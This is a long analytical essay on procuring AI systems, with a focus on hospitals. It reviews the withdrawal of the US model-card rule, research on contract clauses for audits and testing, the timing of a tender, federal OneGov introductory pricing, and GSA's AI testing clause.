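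The freedom to report faults is of little use to a hospital that never looks for them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those had models from their health-record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have done these checks.

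Testing a product can change a hospital's view of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from the vendor Epic on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis and performed well below the figures Epic had given customers.

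Federal regulators then tried to give every hospital some basic information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme, published a rule that added transparency requirements for decision-support software (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about the tool, which the agency called source attributes. They included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks, and how its developer had validated it and would monitor it. People in the industry called the result a model card.

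The agency has now withdrawn the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a physician's blog. HTI-5 was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Until then, a hospital can still ask for the card. HTI-5 does not revise the certification condition on communications, so the ban on silencing users should remain in force.

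According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also thought that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the committees that choose and oversee software. This is a good answer to the complaint about clinicians, because a purchasing team has reason to read validation data even if a nurse on a night shift does not. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review.

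### Paperwork and small providers

The cost argument against legal minimums deserves more weight. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that HTI-5, as first proposed, would save each developer an average of 4,000 hours in the first year. That is roughly the annual work of two full-time employees, which matters far more to a firm of ten people than to a large vendor. ONC also expects lower barriers to bring new developers into the market, and a hospital with more bidders can more credibly threaten to leave.

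Model cards did not account for most of those hours, however. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule removed 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). The agency's headline saving of $1.55 billion (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026) also covers the whole rule.

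Abolishing a common form can also raise costs for small providers. Under the old rule, a developer could write one description of its tool for all its customers. If 50 hospitals now write their own questions into contracts, the developer may have to answer 50 different lists. European finance has had this problem even under a common law, DORA, because it fixes the subjects a contract must cover but leaves much of the wording open. Deutsche Börse complains that the resulting legal fees burden small and medium-sized firms most, and wants standard terms and accredited audits. DORA calls for both sides to consider standard clauses written by public authorities, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022). The AI Omnibus instead eases some requirements for certain categories of business.

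The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer with standard forms, because they can make it easier to comply without learning anything. Burnat and Davidson modelled this problem, in which a provider meets the visible requirement but does little other safety work. Model cards had this weakness, since a developer could fill in all 31 fields accurately and still sell a tool that worked badly at a particular hospital.

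More revealing evidence comes from a pilot scheme in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic discusses the pilot's records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84 per cent. The clinicians therefore approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38), a figure that no description of the tool written before launch could have contained.

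A legal minimum is thus more likely to improve safety if it gives somebody the right to check results. DORA comes closest, because it doesn't let banks rely on certificates alone indefinitely. The AI Act will mostly give deployers documents, and US hospitals will soon have no federal right even to documents for most of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every model update. A developer that has already prepared them for certification would struggle to argue that supplying them costs too much.

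## What studies of software and AI contracts have found

Most buyers of AI, including American hospitals, have to use the contract to secure any evidence beyond what the law requires. Researchers have read several hundred AI contracts to see how often buyers do this. Older studies cover about a thousand contracts for software, IT services and other supplies, and some of these studies also track what happened after signing.

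### Access rights in state AI contracts

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classifies by subject 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. About 77 per cent were boilerplate, such as indemnity clauses. Transparency provisions, which include audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3 per cent, cybersecurity provisions 3.0 per cent, and fairness and accountability provisions 2.4 per cent.

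These percentages are shares of provisions, not of contracts, so the 5.3 per cent for transparency clauses does not mean that one contract in twenty has an audit right. The average contract in the sample has 17.5 provisions, so a single transparency clause would make up 5.7 per cent of it. The 5.3 per cent comes to about 200 clauses, which would be spread across 93 per cent of the contracts if none had more than one, but only 19 per cent if they came in groups of five.

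The 215 contracts contained about 90 clauses on fairness and accountability, so even if each clause was in a different contract, more than half of the contracts had none.

Counting clauses also gives a monthly downtime report the same weight as a right to test the model. Kim and Kesari describe their research as ongoing. They have found more than 1,000 AI contracts in the three states, so the full set may look different.

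Terms left out of a contract may stay out for years. Kim and Kesari also analysed about 600 state AI contracts in a 2023 dataset from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The average term was seven years, more than twice the length of the hospital group's contract, and the median value was about $1 million. More than four in five of the contracts came through one cooperative purchasing programme, in which states reuse terms negotiated by another state, so the 600 contracts reflect far fewer separate negotiations.

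Kim and Kesari argue that the chance to negotiate transparency "largely closes" once a government has signed. Their counts can't test this because they show what contracts contain, not when each clause was added. Their main example is Michigan, which hired Fast Enterprises in 2013 to build an unemployment benefits system that also looked for fraud. Over the next two years, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. The contract had no meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits.

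The ten-year, $78 million contract that Michigan later signed with Deloitte for a replacement had the same omission. Lock-in doesn't explain this well, since the state was moving to a new supplier and had just seen what could go wrong. Evidently, some buyers with bargaining power don't use it to get evidence.

Companies that sell contract-review software and legal services publish surveys of AI vendors' terms. These surveys deserve caution because they often rely on the standard terms that vendors post online, which a large customer would negotiate, and because the publishers have a commercial interest in making the terms look alarming.

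### What public agencies find out

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 public agencies about predictive algorithms the agencies used. The agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as what data an algorithm was trained on or which facts about a person it used. Vendors' claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle, but Brauneis and Goodman also blamed agencies for not insisting on disclosure and not keeping suitable records. Because the study relied on records requests, it may understate what agency staff knew.

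Buyers that do ask for information may get marketing material. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has written a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors, and more than 300 public bodies use it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that a buyer would need. Many vendors treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk chore. They also had reasons to say little, including legal risk, competition and doubt about how readers would interpret their answers.

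Kim and Kesari want states to require such fact sheets from vendors to win and renew contracts. The GovAI experience suggests that this won't be enough. Vendors already have to complete the form to join the coalition, whose reviewers mostly check that no answer is missing. Many of the answers are also public, which encourages vendors to be cautious. A vendor might say much more in a confidential answer that the contract requires, especially if a false one would cost it money, but the 39 forms can't show whether that's true. Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet is mainly useful for starting a conversation that testing or outside evaluation can continue.

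Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Some vendors kept their systems behind a paywall, so a city had to sign a contract before it could test them. Cities often left contracts unchanged when they came up for renegotiation, and several employees regretted the terms after harms came to light. One contract allowed the city only five support calls. Cities could also acquire free and very cheap AI tools without the usual purchasing checks.

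Johnson and colleagues recruited cities through their own contacts and ended up with mostly large ones. Small towns presumably have less bargaining power and fewer specialists, so the sample may make local government look better prepared than it is. The interviews also give only the buyers' side.

### When the vendor is the one at risk

Research on IT outsourcing, in which a company pays a vendor to build or run its computer systems, goes back much further. Much of it starts from the opposite of the hospital group's problem. The vendor spends heavily to learn the client's systems, and the client then pushes down the price, as the publisher did with the owner of the printing press.

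Susarla, Subramanyam and Karhade (2010), in *Contractual Provisions to Mitigate Holdup*, looked for terms that protect such a vendor. They used 103 American contracts from 1992 to 2005, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Karhade worked. Contracts for complex tasks tended to be shorter and to include an option to extend. Clients were more likely to renew contracts that had this option or described the work in detail. Susarla and colleagues reason that the prospect of more work encourages the vendor to invest and discourages both sides from haggling. Companies that already got on well may also have been more likely to include the option.

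The prospect of an extension motivates a provider only if the buyer might refuse it. A year after signing, the hospital group is locked in and would lose 2.8 by leaving over access, so the provider can be almost certain of an extension. An option to extend at the original price and on the same access terms would still stop the provider from using renewal to charge more or withdraw the tests. An option to extend on terms to be agreed later would not give the group that protection.

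Renewal is also a doubtful measure of success in this setting. Susarla and colleagues use it to check whether the contract was well designed, but clients renew when leaving would be too difficult as well as when they are satisfied.

The same problem affects Kim and Kesari's advice to sign shorter contracts with the rule "no test, no renewal". A short contract gives the buyer more chances to add terms and the provider more chances to raise the price. A provider will take the rule seriously only if the buyer could do without the system, or if a law forbids the buyer to renew without a test.

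### Renegotiating a contract

Susarla (2012), in *Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design*, examined 141 IT outsourcing contracts for Pareto-improving amendments, which are renegotiated changes that make at least one side better off and neither worse off. Such amendments were associated with flexibility provisions, a right to terminate for convenience (without having to show a breach), and a right for the vendor to reuse what it had learned. The data came from companies' securities filings and press reports, according to Bhattacharya's note for a doctoral seminar, *Susarla et al 2012*. Companies generally file only their most important contracts, so smaller deals are probably missing.

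The vendor's reuse right would also work well in the hospital's contract. A provider will spend more willingly on a testing interface for one customer if it can sell the same interface to others, whether or not that customer can leave. Flexibility provisions should help too, provided they specify what the provider must do when something changes. If they only require the two sides to talk, the stronger side still decides the outcome.

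Termination for convenience does not transfer well to this case. It would cancel at most the hospital group's committed spending and lost discounts, which account for 0.4 of its switching cost. The remaining 3.6 is three times what the group could gain by leaving. The right is far more valuable during the pilot, when switching costs only 0.7.

A Pareto-improving amendment can also be bad for safety. A provider that expects damaging evidence could buy back the hospital group's access right at a price that leaves both better off. That would be an improvement by Susarla's measure, although patients would lose the benefit of the tests.

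The working paper *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* (Shi and Susarla, 2009) comes closer to the hospital's position because the vendor can hold up the client for more money. In the paper's model, a client with a fixed-price contract needs a change after signing. Either the vendor or an outsider could make the change, and the client pays the vendor a price halfway between their two costs. If the change would cost the vendor $1 million and an outsider $2 million, the client pays $1.5 million.

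The vendor can push this price up by making the system opaque, using proprietary technology or sharing little of what it knows. If that raises the outsider's cost to $3 million, the client pays $2 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the vendor bills for its costs plus any agreed fee, so it gains nothing from opacity but has little reason to keep costs down. The hope of future business can also deter a vendor from cheating under a fixed price, unless the gain from cheating is too large.

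Shi and Susarla tested the model on outsourcing contracts from securities filings. The contracts had a median length of four years. As they predicted, companies that relied on a continuing relationship were more likely to use fixed prices when outsiders' costs varied less, a condition that leaves the vendor less to gain from opacity. Vendors known for bargaining fairly were also more likely to win fixed-price contracts.

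This result applies almost directly to the hospital. Safety evidence is even harder to get elsewhere than a software change, because an outsider can often rewrite a feature, but only the provider has its logs and incident records. The group's only alternative is to replace the whole system. If the provider agreed before signing to supply later tests at cost, it would gain much less from withholding information.

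### How much detail helps

Detailed contracts have benefits regardless of which side made the investment. Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer (2007), in *Complementarity and evolution of contractual provisions*, studied 386 contracts for IT services. Contracts that described the task in more detail also tended to include more detailed contingency planning. Companies that had dealt with each other before put more effort into that planning, which Argyres and colleagues attribute to learning. This result counts against the common idea that trust replaces a written contract.

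A precise definition of an urgent letter would make it easier for the hospital group to specify what happens if a new model ranks urgent letters worse. But the group would learn how to write such a definition by working under the first contract, and by then it would be locked in.

Counting provisions is a crude way to judge a contract. Chen and Bharadwaj (2009) studied 112 IT outsourcing contracts, grouping their provisions under monitoring, property rights, dispute resolution and contingencies. Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink (2016) point out in *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* that Chen and Bharadwaj drew these headings from the text of just three of the contracts. Benaroch and colleagues analysed 210 software development contracts from one large European bank. They could explain more of the variation when they looked separately at clauses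 that guard against misconduct, coordinate the work and allow for change, because a single total hid opposing influences.

How the bank paid also affected contract length. Uncertainty made contracts longer, but the bank tended to pay for uncertain projects by time and materials, which requires less detail at the start, and the two effects cancelled out. A short contract therefore doesn't prove that the parties were careless. Similarly, a long AI contract may cover invoices in detail but omit model changes.

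Cloud customers seem to have recognised some of the dangers early. Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden interviewed providers, customers and lawyers for *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012). Customers negotiated six subjects most: lock-in and exit, the provider's right to change the service unilaterally, liability, service levels, security and privacy, and intellectual property. Interviews like these show what people fought over, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer won. Large customers such as banks could get changes that a small firm, clicking through standard terms, could not.

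### A company whose contracts became stricter

In *Contracting Between Firms* (2018), Iyer and Sautner found that a large European transport company's later contracts with the same supplier were stricter than the first, which would not be expected if buyers simply lost leverage after signing. They read 185 contracts that the company signed with 89 suppliers between 1996 and 2010, and checked each for ten clauses that guard against poor performance. Five let the company monitor the supplier, for example through audits or regular meetings. The other five gave the supplier a financial or legal reason to perform, such as a penalty or a warranty. The average contract had 4.1 of the ten.

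| Measure | Second contract compared with the first |
|---|---|
| All ten clauses | 1.16 more |
| Monitoring clauses | 0.60 more |
| Incentive clauses | 0.56 more |
| All ten clauses, services only | 1.35 more |
| All ten clauses, goods only | 0.04 more |
| Contracts with an audit right | 57 per cent, up from 34 |
| Contracts with a system of performance indicators | 57 per cent, up from 35 |

The first five rows adjust for spending, supplier type and year. The estimate for incentive clauses is less certain than the one for monitoring, and the comparison for goods uses only 21 contracts. Third and later contracts were no stricter than second ones.

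Iyer and Sautner think the company was learning what to monitor. That would explain why the increase came in services, whose quality is harder to observe at the outset. Suppliers with quality problems got more incentive clauses in their next contract, but the number of monitoring clauses rose by about the same amount whether or not there had been problems. If this is right, a buyer has the most bargaining power when it knows least about what to ask for. The quality of an AI system is also hard to observe at the outset, so the hospital group's first contract needs a right broad enough to cover tests nobody has thought of yet.

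The transport company was unusually well placed to add terms later, partly because it could replace many of its suppliers quickly. Its purchasing managers scored how long a switch would take, and at least half the contracts they scored got the lowest possible score. Switching still had a cost, but it was much easier for this company than for a hospital that needs six months just to run two systems side by side.

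The company also spent an average of €4.5 million a year with each supplier, and Iyer and Sautner estimate that doubling that spending was associated with about 0.6 more protective clauses. It assigned purchasing managers to particular suppliers, kept a formal list of the suppliers whose failure would hurt it most, and could rely on efficient courts. Michigan, by contrast, signed a second benefits contract that still lacked the protections missing from the first.

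The company may also have paid for some of its new rights. Contracts with above-market prices had 0.91 more protective clauses than others, and the comparison of first and second contracts doesn't adjust for price. The hospital group would likewise have access a year after signing if it paid 0.975 for it, so a contract can become stricter while the buyer's bargaining position gets worse.

A supplier that refused an audit clause may not have been given a second contract, so its refusal wouldn't appear in the data. That would reflect the company's bargaining strength, and the hospital group couldn't drop a provider it depended on. The company also added these clauses when it signed a new contract, so the study doesn't show that a buyer can win them halfway through an old one.

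The study also offers some direct support for hold-up theory. The company was more likely to obtain a supplier's intellectual property when switching to another supplier would take longer or cost more. Each step up the managers' scale of switching time raised the probability by about 12 percentage points. Owning the designs would let the company move production elsewhere, so it seems to have secured this protection where it expected leaving a supplier to be difficult.

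That protection was about 23 percentage points less common in second contracts. This could reflect lost leverage, since that right would most help the company leave. Iyer and Sautner prefer another explanation, that the company relaxed once a supplier had shown it wouldn't exploit its position. The drop occurred among suppliers that had never renegotiated, which fits their explanation better. But only 20 of the contracts in that comparison involved suppliers that had renegotiated, too few to rule out lost leverage.

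### Whether anyone uses the clauses

Most of this research covers what contracts contain and very little of what people do with them. The transport company had audit rights in 57 per cent of its second contracts, but Iyer and Sautner's data don't show how often it sent an auditor, what the auditor found or whether the supplier fixed it. The outsourcing studies mainly measure renewals and amendments, which are signs of commercial success. A contract could do well on both measures even if the system harmed people outside the contract.

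Comparing failures under contracts with and without audit clauses wouldn't show whether audits help either. The transport company was about 19 percentage points more likely to have audit rights over critical suppliers than over other suppliers. If critical suppliers have more difficult jobs, they may fail more often even when audits help, which would make the audits look useless or even harmful. Iyer and Sautner knew which suppliers had had quality problems but not when, so they couldn't check whether problems became less common after an audit clause appeared.

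A better test would use a change in terms that the buyers didn't choose. If a purchasing cooperative added a testing right to its standard AI contract, for example, researchers could compare hospitals that signed shortly before the change with those that signed shortly after. For each group, they would need to count the hospitals that ran the tests, the times providers resisted, and the urgent letters the systems ranked too low.

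## Getting terms agreed while providers still compete

The hospital group can credibly threaten to leave at the end of its pilot but not at launch, so it should sign its access terms before any integration begins. A purchase can easily run in the opposite order, where the team picks a product, clinicians get used to it in a trial, and someone announces a launch date before the lawyers first read the contract. The table gives a safer order.

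| Step | The group's leverage | What it costs to use | Sign that it is slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the tender | Every bidder wants to qualify | Drafting time, and perhaps fewer bidders | Staff name a favourite product before the tender goes out |
| Score the bids | Access can decide who wins | The group may end up with the second-best system | A bidder answers "to be agreed" and gets full marks |
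| Negotiate with two bidders | The rival will sign if the favourite won't | Legal and staff time for a second negotiation | The rival stops replying, or the favourite learns that it has won |
| Run the pilot | The main contract is still unsigned | Fees, and staff time for tests | Clinicians start to rely on the pilot for real work |
| Sign | The provider earns nothing until the group signs | A later launch | Integration starts on a promise to settle terms afterwards |

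### From tender to signature

If the group attaches its access terms to the tender, bidders can include the cost in their prices and can't later claim the request was a surprise. US federal agencies have had instructions to work in much this way since 2025, when the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

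Under M-25-22, agencies should ask in the tender for protection against lock-in, such as portable data and models, clear licences and open pricing. They must test the systems on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and the vendor must provide the access and time to do so. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and ask for enough detail to check the results. These rules apply to tenders issued from 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date, but not to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

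The group has to decide whether access is a condition of bidding or only earns points. Suppose the favourite beats its rival by 6 points out of 100 on quality, a difference the group values at $0.3 million. At that rate, access should carry 30 points if the group values it at $1.5 million. If access carries only 5, the favourite can refuse it and still beat a rival that grants it by a point.

Points also let a provider refuse access and make up the lost score by cutting its price, which doesn't help patients at other hospitals. For a high-risk use, the group should require the right to run its own tests, access to logs and notice of changes, and award points for the rest. A provider that expects its evidence to be very damaging may withdraw at this stage, but the group is better off learning that now than after launch.

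The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, recommends in its 2026 cheat sheet, *Best practices in AI procurement*, that buyers choose and weight their criteria before they read any proposals. That makes it harder for a team to reduce the points for evaluation access once it has a favourite. The cheat sheet also recommends side-by-side "bake-offs" between systems, checks with other governments that use them, and a short first contract whose renewal depends on results. It gives much less guidance on what a buyer may test after signing.

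Both finalists should agree to the access terms in writing and keep their offers open until the group has signed with one of them. The rival will do this only if it has a real chance of winning. Here it does, because a price cut of more than 0.3 would make up for its weaker system.

Piloting both systems would better protect the group's position, but it is expensive. Leaving after a single pilot would cost the group 0.7, mostly to repeat work with the rival, so a full second pilot could cost almost as much. With two pilots, the group's gain from leaving would stay near 1.2 instead of falling to 0.5. A gain of 0.5 still makes the threat to leave credible, so a small test of the rival's system may be enough, unless the group thinks its estimates could be off by 0.5.

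The pilot should use the same route to the system that the contract will guarantee. If the contract promises a test account on the production system, the group's staff should run their 870 letters through that account without help from the provider's engineers. They may find that the account blocks large batches, or that the logs leave out the model version. In *Contract management for AI technology*, the Open Contracting Partnership warns that customers' security tests sometimes set off a vendor's alarms and interrupt the service, which is better to have happen in a pilot than in a live referral service.

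M-25-22 also recommends that test data resemble real use as closely as possible and that the vendor not be able to see it. A provider that processed the group's letters in the pilot could tune its system to them, so the group should prepare a second set of letters for testing after launch.

A pilot creates dependence even when it goes well. The group can limit this by capping the number of users, setting an end date, and sending letters as exported files instead of building a live connection. Using exported files would lower the cost of leaving by up to 0.2. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors won't allow any testing before a customer signs. In that case, the group can sign a separate contract for the pilot alone, with the price and access terms of the main contract already attached. The Open Contracting Partnership prefers paid pilots, and suggests that buyers who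 are offered a free one ask what the vendor usually charges.

Between the pilot and signature, the group's own managers may press to move quickly. They can keep staff busy with work that would be useful with either provider, such as cleaning up patient records or marking more test letters with the correct urgency, but connecting the preferred provider's system to the appointment software should wait.

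### Near-free introductory offers

Providers can also create dependence by charging almost nothing at first. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged several such offers in August 2025 under a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) first announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1 each. It announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude six days later and added Google's Gemini at 47 cents by the end of the month. All three announcements came shortly before M-25-22's rules took effect.

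By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The offers were due to expire on 30 September. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, had warned in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with a charge for each token used. GSA secured a 50 per cent discount for 27 months with no minimum spend (GSA, 2026), and OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will (2026), *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its offer by a month and then moved to a 40 per cent discount on use (Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer twice,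 most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will (2026), *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

An agency whose use would cost $1 million a year at list prices has gone from paying $1 to paying $500,000 for ChatGPT or $600,000 for Claude. The bill may also be hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which blames vendors for being unclear about how they count and charge for tokens.

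The Department of Health and Human Services shows how dependent an agency can become on one provider. It gave Claude to its staff in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the $1 price about to end, it announced that it would buy Claude without competition while it prepared a competitive tender (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs. Those needs were mostly ordinary chatbot tasks such as drafting and summarising, but the department had defined the requirement as continuing its existing Claude deployment, which no rival could do. Tillipman told Alder that this looked like an admission of dependence.

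The government still has some bargaining power. It obtained large discounts without promising to spend anything. GSA's price list *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", a term GSA now uses for AI), updated on 25 November, still has offers under $1 from Google, Perplexity and xAI. A GSA official said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) that some agencies used the introductory deals to negotiate their own contracts. These reports are all about price and continuity of service. None describes a provider refusing to let an agency test a model, so OneGov is better evidence of dependence than of lost access.

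A buyer still has leverage at the start of a near-free offer, because the provider profits only if people adopt the product and keep using it. If a provider offered the hospital group its system for $1, the group should ask for the same access terms it would seek at full price, plus a written price for the following year. Agencies often lacked that written price. According to the reseller's page for Gemini, customers "must renew at a per user price" when the offer ended.

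Even an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft wants vendors to estimate renewal costs before discounts end, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). The group added that some agencies had been cautious from the start because they didn't know how they would pay for the tools later. That caution may have left them less dependent on the tools.

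Buyers also need to check which models an offer includes. According to a guide from the reseller Carahsoft, the $1 Claude deal covers only the Haiku and Sonnet models. An agency that tested those would have learned little about Anthropic's larger Opus models and would have had to test again before buying them.

### Renewals and resellers

Buyers can acquire an AI system without a tender. Kim and Kesari point out that state governments acquire AI through renewals of older software contracts as well as through new purchases. If the hospital group's records vendor added referral ranking at the next renewal, the group couldn't credibly threaten to replace its whole records system to get test access. But it could decline the new feature and buy ranking from another company, as long as the vendor priced the feature separately and let customers switch it off. The group should ask for a list of new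 and planned AI features well before each renewal, and put any high-risk feature through the same steps as a new purchase.

M-25-22 covers renewals but exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency asks whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. Neither question is about what the AI does, so a popular product could be exempt even if a new AI feature is risky. OMB does suggest that agencies require vendors to give notice before adding AI features.

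In a later memo on bias in language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies to update existing contracts before using any option to extend them. A hospital could likewise settle access terms before extending a contract. This would work best where the hospital could manage without the extension.

When a buyer goes through a reseller, the model's maker may have promised the buyer nothing. GSA's price list directs agencies to a reseller for four of the five AI companies it lists. Each side's rights depend on who holds the contract and how the model reaches the user, according to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A reseller could promise test access in good faith and then find that the maker won't allow it.

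The group should therefore ask each reseller to attach the maker's written consent to its bid. The maker has a reason to agree while the sale is still uncertain.

### What small buyers can do

A small clinic may have to accept whatever terms it finds on the provider's website. Suppose its contract would earn the provider a margin of $60,000, but the full set of evidence would cost the provider $450,000. The provider would rather lose the clinic than supply the evidence. Eight such clinics would bring in a combined margin of $480,000, which just covers the cost if one set of tests and reports can serve them all.

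Shared templates make it easier for small buyers to ask for the same terms. San José, California, began organising what became the GovAI Coalition after vendors hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition had more than 150 members by March 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

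The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form on which vendors state what their system is for, how they trained it and what its default settings are, among other things. The coalition also publishes a vendor agreement with standard contract clauses, which a town without a technology lawyer can attach to its tender. Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors have often answered the FactSheet vaguely. A buyer can make the completed form part of the contract, so that a false answer is a breach.

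A template doesn't stop buyers from giving in one at a time. Cooperative purchasing gives them more leverage because the state negotiating the shared contract can bargain with all the business that may follow.

The other buyers, however, join after the competition has ended. If the lead state did not ask for test access, every town that joins gets a contract without it, and the provider has little reason to reopen the terms for any one town. Kim and Kesari warn that such contracts can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. If ten groups like the hospital group joined a contract without access and each bought access after integration for $0.975 million, they would pay a total of $9.75 million for access that the lead buyer might have got within the original price.

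The lead buyer on a shared contract may also have had a different use in mind. Terms that are adequate for drafting letters may be too weak for ranking patients. Before joining, a buyer should read the access terms and ask whether it can add its own. If it can't, it could use the contract only for low-risk work and press for better terms before the next tender.

A buyer that can't change any terms can still choose between providers. It can check whether each provider's standard terms allow automated testing and log exports, include dated model versions, and require notice of changes. A slightly worse system may be worth accepting for these terms, just as the hospital group would give up 0.3 in quality for access worth 1.5. Many providers reserve the right to rewrite their online terms, so the clinic should look for a provider that fixes its terms for the length of the subscription.

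### Whether demands drive suppliers away

Heavy demands can delay a purchase and put off bidders. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the Pentagon and interviewed some of them. The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne considers among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They preferred contracts that the buyer awards quickly and that both sides negotiate and adjust as the work proceeds. Fixed requirements deterred them, as did rules unknown in the commercial market.

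Bowne's thesis covers defence contracting in general, so it can't show how much a request for test access would deter a firm. It also dates from early 2023, before most of the current market for language models existed. A firm that complains about the rules may still bid, especially if the customer is large. A hospital group has less to offer than the Pentagon, so it should take the warning more seriously.

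Special terms can be expensive for a provider to meet. GSA plans to limit what vendors may do with government data, and another Lawfare essay points out that such limits may require separate systems, new controls and commitments from the vendor's own suppliers. Buyers may then face higher prices, fewer features or less competition.

The reaction to GSA's draft AI clause suggests that a buyer is less likely to lose its access terms if it keeps them separate from unrelated demands. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agreed that agencies had too little authority to test AI and weak rights to leave, but she thought the draft put too much into one clause by combining buyer protections with sourcing rules and politically motivated conditions. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that after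 GSA revised the clause, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, among other things.

The hospital group can compare the cost of delay with the cost of asking for access late. Suppose each month without the system costs the group $0.1 million. Buying access after integration would cost $0.975 million, so the group could negotiate for up to nine months and still lose less money than it would by asking late. The group should also count the effect on patients, who would spend those months waiting for a system that may get urgent cases seen sooner. If the system is good, a long negotiation could do more harm than a missing clause.

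Losing a bidder could do the group more harm than a delay. If the rival withdraws, the group can only threaten to do without the system, and the favourite may guess that it won't carry out the threat. The group could cut the provider's cost of access by 40 per cent, from 0.45 to 0.27, by asking only for its own tests, logs and notice of changes. To find out whether it needs to, it can show draft terms to likely bidders before the tender and ask which terms would stop them from bidding.

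## Wording the right to test and audit

The hospital group can base its draft terms for bidders on the final version of GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers products such as chatbots and AI agents if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* as policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation.

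*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. The structure is worth copying, but several of the duties are weaker than they first appear.

### What the clause requires

| Subject | What the provider must do | How firm the duty is | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's own benchmarks | Accept automated tests of the system as users have it, and supply tools for them | The right is firm, but supplying tools takes only "best efforts" | When the government decides to test |
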